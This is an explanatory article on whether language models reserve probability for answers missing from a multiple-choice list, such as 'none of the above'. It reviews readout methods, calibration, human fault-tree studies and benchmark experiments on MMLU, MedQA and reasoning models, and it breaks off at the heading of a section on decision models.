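# Do language models assign credence to unlisted alternatives such as "none of the above"?

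## What residual credence is and how it could be read from a language model

A multiple-choice question may not list the right answer. Suppose someone asks a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, for the capital of Australia and offers two answers, (A) Sydney and (B) Melbourne. The capital is Canberra. A model that has this information and is free to write anything may reply that neither answer is right. If it has to answer with a single letter, it will probably return A. A model that has incorrectly learned that Sydney is the capital would also return A, so a reader who sees only the letter cannot tell the two models apart.

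Researchers have built many tests from exam questions whose correct option is "none of the above", medical cases in which the true disease is missing from the list, and questions that have no answer. These tests provide evidence on whether a model reserves some probability for unlisted answers. This matters to anyone who relies on a model's confidence scores, because a score of 0.8 for Sydney has a different meaning if the answer must be Sydney or Melbourne than if it could be another city.

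### Credence, option sets and the catch-all

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For a language model, it means a probability that an observer attributes to the model based on its outputs or internal states. It is disputed whether anything inside the model is itself a credence.

The answers that a question explicitly offers form its option set, and the wrong ones among them are distractors. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers only Sydney and Melbourne, both are distractors. Residual credence is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer being outside the option set. An examiner can let the model express it by adding "none of the above", an option that is correct exactly when no other option is. In a forced choice without that option, the model must pick a listed answer even if all of them are wrong. Abstention means declining to give a definite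 answer or saying that none can be given. It differs from residual credence because a model may abstain when it cannot decide between Sydney and Melbourne, even if it gives almost no probability to any other city.

The catch-all is the hypothesis that something other than the listed hypotheses is true. Dessalles (2011), in *A Structural Model of Intuitive Probability*, points out that the classical definitions of probability, including the subjective ones of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, require explicit knowledge of all the alternatives, and asks how beings that are not omniscient could then assign probabilities at all. He defines the probability of an event by how much simpler it is than expected, which does not require knowing the alternatives. Adding a catch-all instead makes the list of alternatives complete by definition, but the catch-all has no content of its own, which makes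 it hard to update on evidence.

What residual credence consists of depends on whether the model can name the missing answer when asked the question without options. If the missing answer is Canberra, the model will name it, so its residual credence is little more than its credence in Canberra.

A model could produce other answers that it has not yet given. For example, when asked for the causes of an unusual symptom, it may name five but miss the correct one, which it gives only on its fiftieth attempt. Statisticians have long used the Good-Turing estimate to judge from a sample the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared.

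The model may also have no concept of some unlisted answers. A physicist in 1860 could have doubted that either chemical burning or gravitational contraction makes the Sun shine, without any notion of nuclear fusion. Her residual credence could not have been a sum of credences in particular unlisted answers, because she had none in mind. It would have had to come from other evidence, such as the poor fit of both theories with the age of the Earth, or earlier lists that had turned out to be incomplete. A model that rejects Sydney and Melbourne as Australia's capital has an easier task, because it can compare the list with an answer it recalls.

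### Five readouts and a dispute about them

A readout is a way of getting a probability from a model. Token probabilities are the probabilities the network assigns at every step to each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary; an experimenter reads off the values for "A" and "B". A stated number is what the model writes when someone asks how confident it is. Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the replies. A typed output comes from a decision model, which returns a probability for each predefined answer instead of text. Vendors also sell decision models as "System One" models. A probe is a small separate network that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from the larger network's activations.

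These readouts differ in how well they can capture residual credence. A stated number can measure it directly if the model is asked how likely it is that the right answer is missing. Sampling can show it only if the model is free to give an unlisted answer such as "Canberra" instead of having to reply with a letter. A typed output can include it only if the designer has defined an answer such as "other".

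Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether any readout shows a credence. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mostly mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest, in the sense of reporting their own states faithfully, as well as to produce useful numbers. Some note that a model could reach good calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person, a remark that makes sense only if there is something besides the imitation to get right. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, the standard techniques may fail to track them, so the attributions could be generally false.

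Keeling and Street think a model's own reports are weak evidence that it has credences, because training makes models reproduce human talk about confidence whether or not they have any. Probes look more promising, since researchers have trained them to predict better than chance, from a model's activations, whether a sentence is true. The activations therefore hold information about truth, but Keeling and Street reply that this information need not be a belief, because a probe would also succeed on a system whose desires happened to correlate with the facts. Representing sentences as true or false is also not the same as representing degrees of confidence in them.

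They also raise difficulties for each technique separately. A stated number is one draw from a random process, and another draw might give another number. Repeating the question deals with that but brings in the settings of the sampler. The most important is temperature, $T$, a number chosen by the user that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If $x_k$ is the network's raw score for token $k$, the probability of that token is

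$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives 0.80 to A and 0.20 to B at temperature $T=1$. The same scores yield 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T=2$. A hundred sampled answers would therefore include about 94 As at the lower setting and 67 at the higher, although the model is unchanged. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training (typically 1), with no truncation of unlikely tokens, is a natural setting, but they see no reason to think that the resulting frequencies reflect the model's credences.

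With token probabilities the trouble is that they belong to pieces of text, while credences belong to propositions, and some principle has to connect the two. Keeling and Street try out several on the question whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Equating the credence with the probability of "Yes" ignores "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding these synonyms leaves another gap, because the network also puts some probability on irrelevant tokens ("triangle" and "Basingstoke" are their examples), so that the affirmations and denials together do not reach 1. The obvious repair is to divide by the total for affirmations and denials:

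$$cr(X)=\frac{P(\text{Yes and synonyms})}{P(\text{Yes and synonyms})+P(\text{No and synonyms})}.$$

They object that the division used in the repair discards not only irrelevant words like "Basingstoke" but also "unsure", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which express a legitimate attitude to the proposition without affirming or denying it. If these words are kept, nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of the word "Yes" and a 12% probability of the word "probably" into one number. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changes the probabilities.

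The objection to dividing is especially strong for residual credence, because doubt about the list would appear partly in the discarded tokens. The wider argument shows that no readout can simply be treated as a credence, but it is compatible with a weaker claim, that a readout responds to the absence of the right answer. Suppose an experimenter deletes the right answer, Canberra, from a list and changes nothing else, and the share of "none of the above" rises from 5% to 60%. Something in the model has responded to the deletion, whatever we call its internal state. Most of the experimental evidence on unlisted answers is evidence for this weaker claim.

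### What normalization hides

Many experiments rescale the probabilities of the listed options so that they sum to 1. The result is a normalized probability, and it contains a trap. Let $p_i$ be the credence in option $i$ and $r$ the residual credence, so that all the $p_i$ together with $r$ make 1. A forced choice asks in effect for the probability of each option on the assumption that the right answer is on the list. The list has probability $1-r$, so the definition of conditional probability gives

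$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-r}.$$

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.08 in Sydney, 0.02 in Melbourne and 0.90 in something unlisted. Dividing the first two figures by their sum, 0.10, gives a report of 0.80 and 0.20. A model with credences of 0.80 and 0.20 in the two cities and no residual credence would give the same report, as would one with 0.40, 0.10 and a residual of 0.50. Any $r$ below 1 is compatible with this report, so high confidence in a forced choice does not prove that residual credence is absent.

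Token probabilities are an unreliable measure of $r$, even before they are rescaled. If "A" and "B" together receive 0.93, some of the missing 0.07 may belong to a line break, to the word "The" at the start of a full sentence, or to a lower-case "a", none of which expresses doubt about the list. The 0.93 can also overstate the model's credence in the listed options, because an instruction to answer with one letter can push nearly all the probability onto letters, even in a model that would name Canberra without the instruction. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of the final letter also depends on that particular reasoning.

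Measures of calibration have the same problem. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. For example, 80% of answers given a probability of 0.8 should be right. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports poor calibration in people who judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which call for about 99% correct answers, 73% of their answers were correct.

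The usual summary measure for models is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes in each bin $b$ the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with the number of answers in each bin, $n_b$, as weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, and 0 is a perfect score. Suppose a model assigns 0.80 to its top option on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its error is 0. If the examiner deletes the right answer from half of the questions, spread evenly over the ones the model got right and wrong, and the model still reports 0.80 under a forced choice, it gets 40 right and its error is 0.40. The first result is valid only for lists that contain the answer. The second looks like gross overconfidence, but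 a model with ample residual credence could produce it, because the forced choice gives the model no way to report that credence.

### Why one rate is not enough

Adding "none of the above" lets a model express residual credence, but how often the model chooses that option means little by itself. A model that always chose it would score 100% on questions where it is correct. An experimenter needs to know both how often the model chooses "none of the above" when it is correct and how often the model chooses it when a listed answer is correct.

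Suppose that Model X chooses "none of the above" on 60% of the questions where that option is correct and 55% of those where it is wrong, while Model Y chooses it on 40% and 5%. If half of all questions lack a correct listed answer, the chance that the answer is missing when X picks "none of the above" is 0.60/(0.60+0.55), or 52%. For Y it is 0.40/(0.40+0.05), or 89%. X picks the option more often than Y when it is correct, but almost as often when it is wrong. Y distinguishes the two kinds of question better, though it misses most of the questions where the option is correct.

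A low rate of choosing "none of the above" can also come from habit. Examiners nearly always list the right answer, so the list is evidence that the answer is on it, and a model trained on many exams might reasonably start with a small $r$. Lack of knowledge can also lower the rate. A model that has never learned the capital of Australia cannot detect that Canberra is missing, so choosing Sydney is more a sign of missing knowledge than of a lack of residual credence. The least confounded design therefore takes questions that the model answers correctly when the right option is listed, removes that option, and compares how often the model chooses "none of the above" with and without it. Even this design covers only unlisted answers that the model has learned.

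### What people do with an incomplete list

People also have trouble with incomplete lists. The standard demonstration is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which used a diagram of why a car might fail to start. Engineers use these diagrams, called fault trees, to sort a system's possible failures into branches. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting-failure delays fell under each branch, with the estimates summing to 100. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed.

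The instructions stated that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and introduced the catch-all for that reason. Whatever the full-tree group had assigned to the deleted branches should therefore have moved to "all other problems". The table gives the mean proportions that Slovic and colleagues report. The columns headed "rescaled" are calculated from the full-tree figures and show what would result if people forgot the deleted branches entirely and scaled up the remaining figures, including the catch-all, to sum to 1.

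| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Battery, fuel and engine kept (29 people) | Rescaled | Starting, ignition and mischief kept (26 people) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | 0.432 | – | – |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | – | 0.357 | 0.417 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | 0.316 | – | – |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | – | – | 0.343 | 0.308 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.124 | – | – |
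| Mischief | 0.051 | – | – | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.128 | 0.227 | 0.167 |
| All other problems, if people had moved everything | – | 0.468 | – | 0.611 | – |

In the group that kept battery, fuel and engine, the catch-all should have grown sixfold, from 0.078 to 0.468, but it only nearly doubled. The group's four figures are all within 0.012 of the rescaled ones, so these students behaved almost exactly as if they had normalized over the branches they saw. The group without the battery branch did somewhat better, giving the catch-all 0.227 when it should have given 0.611. Both comparisons use other students' judgments of the full tree as the standard, not repair statistics, so the experiment shows that people were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth about cars. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures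 from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

Expertise helps a little. Slovic and colleagues describe a repetition of the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and call them almost as insensitive as lay people. The mechanics gave the catch-all a probability of 0.215 when it should have been 0.441. About 41% of the probability that should have moved to the catch-all did so, compared with 16% among the students who saw the same pruned tree. This difference is suggestive at most, because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later article on what psychologists came to call pruning bias, similarly found that people with more knowledge of the domain were less biased but still adjusted too little.

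Psychologists have disagreed about the cause of this shortfall. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations: availability (people do not think of causes that are out of view), ambiguity (it is unclear which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes). The counterpart of credibility in exams is trust in the examiner to have listed the correct answer. If credibility explains much of the shortfall, a small residual credence is partly a judgement about the source of the list and should grow when the source looks careless.

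A more general account came from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different values. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ against an alternative $A$ is

$$P(H,A)=\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(A)},$$

where $s$ stands for support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Unpacking a description into its parts tends to raise its support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems likelier than "death from an accident", though the two cover the same deaths. A catch-all is about as packed as a description can be. In the full fault tree "all other problems" received 0.30 times as much probability as the battery; in the pruned tree, where the phrase also had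 to cover starting, ignition and mischief, it received 0.32 times as much, and 1.77 was due.

Support theory predicts subadditivity, meaning that the judged probabilities of several exclusive parts add up to more than the judged probability of the whole. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) found this effect among experienced auditors working in their own field. When a hypothesis about an audit client was split into four equivalent ones, its judged likelihood more than doubled. For only two hypotheses, one of which must be true, the theory predicts that the judgements sum to 1. This prediction is less secure, since *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, found sums both above and below 1.

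Subadditivity also has an explanation that does not depend on packing. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and misread each case with some small chance $d$. An event of true probability $P$ then gets an average estimate of $P+d-2dP$, which is closer to one half than $P$ is. On average, the estimates for $n$ exclusive parts of an event add up to $(n-1)d$ more than the estimate for the whole. With $d=0.05$ and four parts, the excess is 0.15. For two exclusive events of which one must happen, the errors cancel and the estimates sum to 1 on average, as probability theory requires. Random error alone can therefore look like a bias against packed descriptions, and it could do so when a language model's noisy answers about separate alternatives are added up. It does not explain the fault-tree results, however.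 This kind of error would leave a catch-all that should have received 0.468 roughly where it was, but the students put it at 0.140.

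## Exam questions in which the right answer is "none of the above"

The most direct test of residual credence is to replace the right answer to an exam question with "none of the above". Most researchers who run this test use MMLU, a standard exam for language models with 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Nearly every model they tried chose "none of the above" less often than it had chosen the original answer. The shortfall varies widely between models and is large for many of them, but some of it has causes other than a lack of residual credence.

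### The first replacement test

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied four Anthropic models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The large ones gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but a model can do that by comparing the listed options without judging whether any of them is right. To test whether the models could also make that judgment, the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU this was option D, so "none of the above" was correct only where D had been the right answer.

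Accuracy fell sharply when option D became "none of the above". The probabilities for D were also much less well calibrated than when it was an ordinary answer, because even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Showing a model a few solved questions first often improves its performance, but five did not remove the bias here, and twenty did no better.

The same models did well when they judged one answer at a time. Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each question and asked the models whether each was true or false. The largest model's probabilities were close to the actual share of true answers, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. In principle, separate judgements could reveal credence in unlisted answers that a model's choice of option does not show, because that credence would be the probability left over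 from the listed answers. But calibration is an average over many questions, so this result does not show that the probabilities for any single question add up sensibly. A randomly chosen wrong answer is also easier to reject than the most tempting one.

In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren and colleagues (2023) had a model evaluate answers it had generated itself, and used the probability of "none of the above" as an uncertainty score. Such a score can still be useful if the model is biased against the phrase. If a model gives the phrase a probability of 0.02 when one of its answers is good and 0.10 when all of them are bad, both figures are too low to count as its residual credence, but they still rank the two cases correctly.

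### Choosing the least incorrect option

A model may fail the replacement test because it does not know the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, removed most of this doubt. They used knowledge questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. For each of seven models, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the right option with "none of the above". In a separate test, they turned each option into a statement for the model to accept or reject. The table gives their results on MMLU, in per cent. Only the last column comes from prompts with solved examples.

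| Model | Right option accepted as true | Wrong option rejected as false | "None of the above" chosen when correct | The same, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3 | 43.7 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70.3 | 52.5 | 17.2 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 | 31.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 24.7 | 40.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 23.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 | 50.6 |
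| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 | 68.6 |

Without the replacement, every model would have scored 100% on these questions. "None of the above" was also the right answer in the solved examples, so a model could have improved by copying that answer. But LLaMA 2 13B got worse with the examples, falling from 12.3% to zero on the medical questions. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored above 50%, and even at its best GPT-4o missed almost a third of the questions.

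Wang and colleagues propose that models pick the least incorrect option. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model would rank Canberra above Sydney without rejecting Sydney, so it would choose Sydney if Canberra were removed. The true-or-false results fit this hypothesis well. On questions it always answered correctly, LLaMA 3 70B accepted 58.3% of the wrong options as true, or about 1.7 of the three per question. The average for GPT-4o was about 0.8. If LLaMA's replies were read as credences, the listed options alone would add up to more than 1, leaving nothing for an unlisted answer. A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this, so the replies are weak evidence about any one option.

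They ran four further tests of the hypothesis. One compared the average probability of the word "yes" for right options with its average probability for the most favoured wrong option. In LLaMA 3 8B, these averages on MMLU were 16.4% for right options and 16.3% for wrong ones. Across four open models and both sets of questions, the average for wrong options was between 84% and 99% of the average for right options. The comparison is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the average for wrong options includes only cases in which the model had mistakenly accepted them.

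Another test replaced the right option with meaningless characters and allowed the reply "no answer". Even LLaMA 3 70B struggled to follow this instruction, so the researchers report results for only two models. GPT-4o replied "no answer" on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on about 33%. This is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the models sometimes chose a wrong option even though the list no longer contained "none of the above".

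The last two tests used questions that the models had originally answered wrongly. When the prompt asked for every correct option, the models included the right one in 79% to 94% of cases and their earlier wrong choice in 67% to 92%. They had evidently not ruled out the right answer when they first chose another. However, a model that ticked every option would score 100% on both measures. When the researchers replaced the earlier wrong choice with meaningless characters, the models switched to the right answer in 31% to 58% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options.

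The replacement results are the strongest part of this evidence because the models had shown that they knew enough to reject the listed answers. But the experiment measured only how often models chose "none of the above" when it was correct, not how often they chose it when a listed answer was correct.

### Twenty-eight models on MMLU

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, added a version that bears on this second rate. They gave 28 models each question in its ordinary form, then with "none of the above" replacing the right answer, and then with it replacing a randomly chosen distractor. The models reasoned step by step before answering. GPT-4o selected the questions that suited the change. It was meant to exclude those where another choice becomes defensible once the right answer is removed, as "an embryo" does in a question about the stages before birth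 when "a fetus" is removed.

Average accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" was correct. DeepSeek-V3 did best in that condition, falling from 90.8% to 65.7%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%. The fall from 63.2% to 28.5% given in the paper's conclusion is for a single model, a version of LLaMA 3 8B that the researchers had trained further on ordinary questions.

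When "none of the above" replaced a distractor, average accuracy was 67.4%. A model that ignored the phrase should have scored slightly higher on these questions than on the originals, because they had one fewer real distractor. The fall of 6.4 points suggests that the models sometimes chose "none of the above" when the right answer was listed. They did so on at most 32.6% of the questions, the share they got wrong for any reason. DeepSeek-V3 did so on at most 14.8%, and it chose "none of the above" on 65.7% of the questions where that was the right answer. If half of all questions lacked their right answer, it would be right at least 82% of the time when it chose the phrase. The model evidently responds to the missing answer, though often not strongly enough to change its choice.

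Larger models choose "none of the above" correctly more often, but they still do much worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Among the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy when "none of the above" was the right answer rose from 27.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41.2% at 7 billion and 53.1% at 72 billion. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose more, so the gap widened from 35.5 points in the smallest of these models to 40.0 in the largest. The larger models had more of the knowledge needed to reject the listed answers, but they did not use a clearly larger share of it.

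To see whether models became less confident when "none of the above" was the correct answer, Tam and colleagues measured the token probability that GPT-4o-mini gave its chosen option. This probability fell by 0.03 on average, with the largest drop in international law (0.06) and a rise of 0.01 in college mathematics. The model's accuracy on the same change fell by about 40 points, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the model answered immediately in the confidence test and reasoned first in the accuracy test. Unlike a forced choice, the list included an option for expressing doubt, yet the model gave almost as much probability to its choices as before, even though many of them were now wrong.

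The loss was smallest in mathematics and largest in subjects that call for judgement. The paper's main text gives declines of 18% in college mathematics and 66.3% in business ethics, while its abstract gives 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics. Its explanation is plausible whichever figures are right. The model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and then look for it on the list, but with a business ethics question it is more likely to compare the options with each other, and one of them will always look best.

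People also score lower when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues, who tested only models, cite DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014), in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 on such questions. The students lost about a third of their score and the 28 models lost about half, but they took different exams, so these figures can't show that models are worse than people.

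Further training made LLaMA 3 8B more likely to choose "none of the above" whether or not it was right. On questions where the phrase was correct, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 49.5% after training on good sample answers, and to 57.7% after training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. On questions where the phrase was a distractor, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 55.0% and 54.7%, respectively. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model had also become better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The results were similar on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that the training had not included. With the paired training, accuracy there rose by 20.7 points where the phrase was correct and fell by 9.0 points where it was not.

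### Medical exams and reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This should help with the replacement test, since a model that works out its own answer can notice that it is missing from the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared two such models with four ordinary ones on questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. They replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers", and a clinician checked that this was correct in the altered question.

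The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 92.7% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B lost the most, falling from 80.9% to 42.7%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. The test had only 68 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's loss amounts to six questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. That conclusion may be premature, because a model could work out the right treatment and then choose the closest listed option.

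*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) has the most informative comparison. Each question had $k$ options in shuffled order, one of which was "No other option is correct". This phrase replaced the right answer in one out of $k$ questions and a wrong answer in the rest. In one format, the model answered freely before seeing the options. The table gives both rates for some of the models compared. The last column is calculated from these rates for an exam in which half of the questions lack their right answer.

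| Model | Chose the phrase when it was correct | Chose it when a listed answer was correct | Chance that the answer is missing when the model chooses the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 58% | 6% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 60% | 8% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 44% | 12% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 10% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 37% | 49% |

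The DeepSeek-R1 models here are smaller networks trained to imitate the full one, and the two larger ones clearly distinguish complete lists of answers from incomplete ones. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B choose "none of the above" at similar rates when it is correct, 48% and 46%, but Qwen2.5's choice of the phrase is almost no evidence that it is correct. Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models choose the phrase selectively, but QwQ-32B, which is also a reasoning model, does not.

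All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models, using questions about long passages provided in the prompt. They grouped five questions about each passage and deleted the right answers to two of them. The model answered in three formats. In the first, each question had its own options, including a printed "none of these". The second omitted that option, but the instructions said the model could answer "none". The third pooled the options for all five questions in a single list, and the instructions again allowed "none". The table shows how often the model chose a wrong answer instead of "none" when the right answer had been deleted. The last column shows how often it made the opposite error in the first format, choosing "none of these" when the right answer was listed.

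| Model | "None of these" printed | Instruction only | Pooled list | Declined wrongly, printed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 30.0% | 69.8% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7% | 49.7% | 67.7% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.0% | 57.2% | 87.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2% | 77.7% | 99.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 18.9% |

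Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model from Google, correctly declined almost 90% of the questions whose answer was missing. That is far above the MMLU results from 2024 and 2025, but reading questions are probably easier because the model can find the missing answer in the passage instead of recalling it. In the pooled format, the model's share of wrong answers to such questions rose from 16.7% on the reading passages to 31% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 38% on GPQA. The researchers switched reasoning off where they could and set it to its lowest level otherwise. How the strongest models of 2026 would do on this test with reasoning fully on is unknown.

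### Why a low rate need not mean that residual credence is missing

A model's choice shows only which option it rated most probable. A model that gave "none of the above" 0.40 and one wrong option 0.45 on every question would never choose the phrase, although its residual credence would be substantial. The remedy is to record the probability of the phrase itself, with and without the right answer on the list. The confidence test by Tam and colleagues records only the probability of the option the model chose. Even the probability of the phrase could be low for reasons unrelated to the model's doubts about the list.

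Some low scores may reflect errors in the answer key. Deleting the official answer makes "none of the above" correct only if no other option is acceptable. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure spoils some questions. Bedi and colleagues altered 100 questions and kept 68 after a clinician checked them. If a similar share of unchecked medical questions were unsuitable, a perfect model could score little more than 68% on them. GPT-4o's score of 67.5% on Wang and colleagues' medical questions, when given solved examples, would then be close to the maximum. The problem is smaller in Eltahir and colleagues' reading questions. When three models screened those for a second acceptable answer, at least two of the models found one in 7.5% of the questions.

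The selection of MMLU questions in the study by Tam and colleagues is also uncertain. On a sample of 200 questions, people and GPT-4o agreed 72.4% of the time about which ones suited the change. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and cannot exceed the raw agreement, so at least one figure must be wrong. If the 72.4% is right, more than a quarter of the selections are open to dispute.

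The shortfall remains when experts check the questions for wrong answer keys. Llama-3.3-70B lost 38 points on questions that a clinician had approved. GPT-4o answered fewer than 62% of them correctly, although the article's text and table disagree about which of three scores is GPT-4o's. Wrong keys can therefore explain part of the low rates, but not the large differences between models on the same checked questions.

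Another possible explanation is the wording of the option. "Canberra" names an answer, but "none of the above" refers to the other options and can be assessed only after all of them. A model that chooses options by how well their words fit the question is unlikely to favour such a phrase. Wording does affect accuracy. Tam and colleagues found that a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters was correct on 32.3% of questions with "None of the above" and 13.4% with "Answer not found". GPT-4o-mini was correct on 47.6% and 37.6%. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports a similar effect for GPT-3.5 on five-option arithmetic problems whose last option was always correct. The model scored 32.3% when that option was "None of the above" and 16.7% when it was "Something else". With eleven options, the scores were nearly the same, at 12.0% and 11.3%.

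These results show that the rate depends on the phrase, but not that the phrase causes the shortfall. If it did, removing it and letting the model decline in another way should help. In the experiment by Eltahir and colleagues, this made the results worse. On questions without a right answer, Qwen3-8B gave an answer instead of declining 45.7% of the time when the list contained "none of these", and 97.5% of the time when only the instructions mentioned the possibility. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) also reports that decision models choose "none of the above" on 93% to 100% of lists filled with random wrong choices, so models can handle a phrase that refers to other options.

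A cleaner control would use an option that also refers to other options but doesn't reject them, such as "A and C are both correct", in questions where it is true. If models missed this option as often as "none of the above", their difficulty would be with options that refer to other options, whereas if they missed only "none of the above", it would be with rejecting the list. Another version could let the model write in its own answer. If a model asked for Australia's capital writes in "Canberra", but picks Sydney when "none of the above" replaces the write-in option, it knows the answer but fails to use "none of the above" to express it.

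The explanation hardest to rule out is that "none of the above" is seldom correct in the exams from which models learn. Tam and colleagues found the phrase among the options of only 352 MMLU questions, or 2.5%. How much this matters depends on how often the phrase is correct when it does appear. Suppose a model first recalls an answer and then looks for it on the list. It fails to find it in 90% of the questions where "none of the above" is correct and, because its memory is sometimes wrong, in 10% of the others. If the phrase is correct in a quarter of all questions that offer it, the chance that it is correct when the model's answer is absent is

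$$\frac{0.9\times 0.25}{0.9\times 0.25+0.1\times 0.75}=0.75.$$

If "none of the above" is correct in only a tenth of the questions, the same calculation gives 0.50, and if it is correct in one out of fifty, 0.16. The model has the same knowledge in all three cases. In the last case it would be right to prefer a plausible listed answer, but an experimenter who had made "none of the above" correct in every question would count that choice as a failure.

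Some of the evidence fits this account. ChatGPT-3.5's rate on MMLU rose from 23.7% to 48.5% after it was given solved examples in which "none of the above" was correct. The training experiment with LLaMA 3 8B raised the rate even more, partly by making the model choose the phrase more readily. However, twenty solved examples did not help the 2022 models, though those examples came from the whole test, so the phrase was correct in only some of them.

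Reasoning models may even expect "none of the above" to be right more often than it is. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, reasoning models chose "No other option is correct" 55.8% of the time and other models chose it 30.1% of the time, though it was correct in 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question in which such an option was likely to be right. If these models still choose the phrase too rarely when they can see the question, its rarity in training data cannot be the main cause. A better explanation would be that plausible wrong answers attract them.

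A model might give "none of the above" a low probability because the option is rarely correct or because the model has no residual credence. To tell which, an experimenter can keep the questions fixed, vary how often the option is correct, and tell the model the true share each time. If the model merely starts from a low expectation, the probability it gives the option should rise with the announced share on both complete and incomplete lists. At any given share, that probability should still be clearly higher when the right answer is missing from the list. A model with no residual credence would show no such difference, even on questions that an expert has checked and that the model answers correctly in their ordinary form. No experiment so far combines all of these controls. Without them, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger DeepSeek-R1 models show a clear difference between complete and incomplete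 lists, but QwQ-32B does not.

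## Decision models given lists with no correct choice

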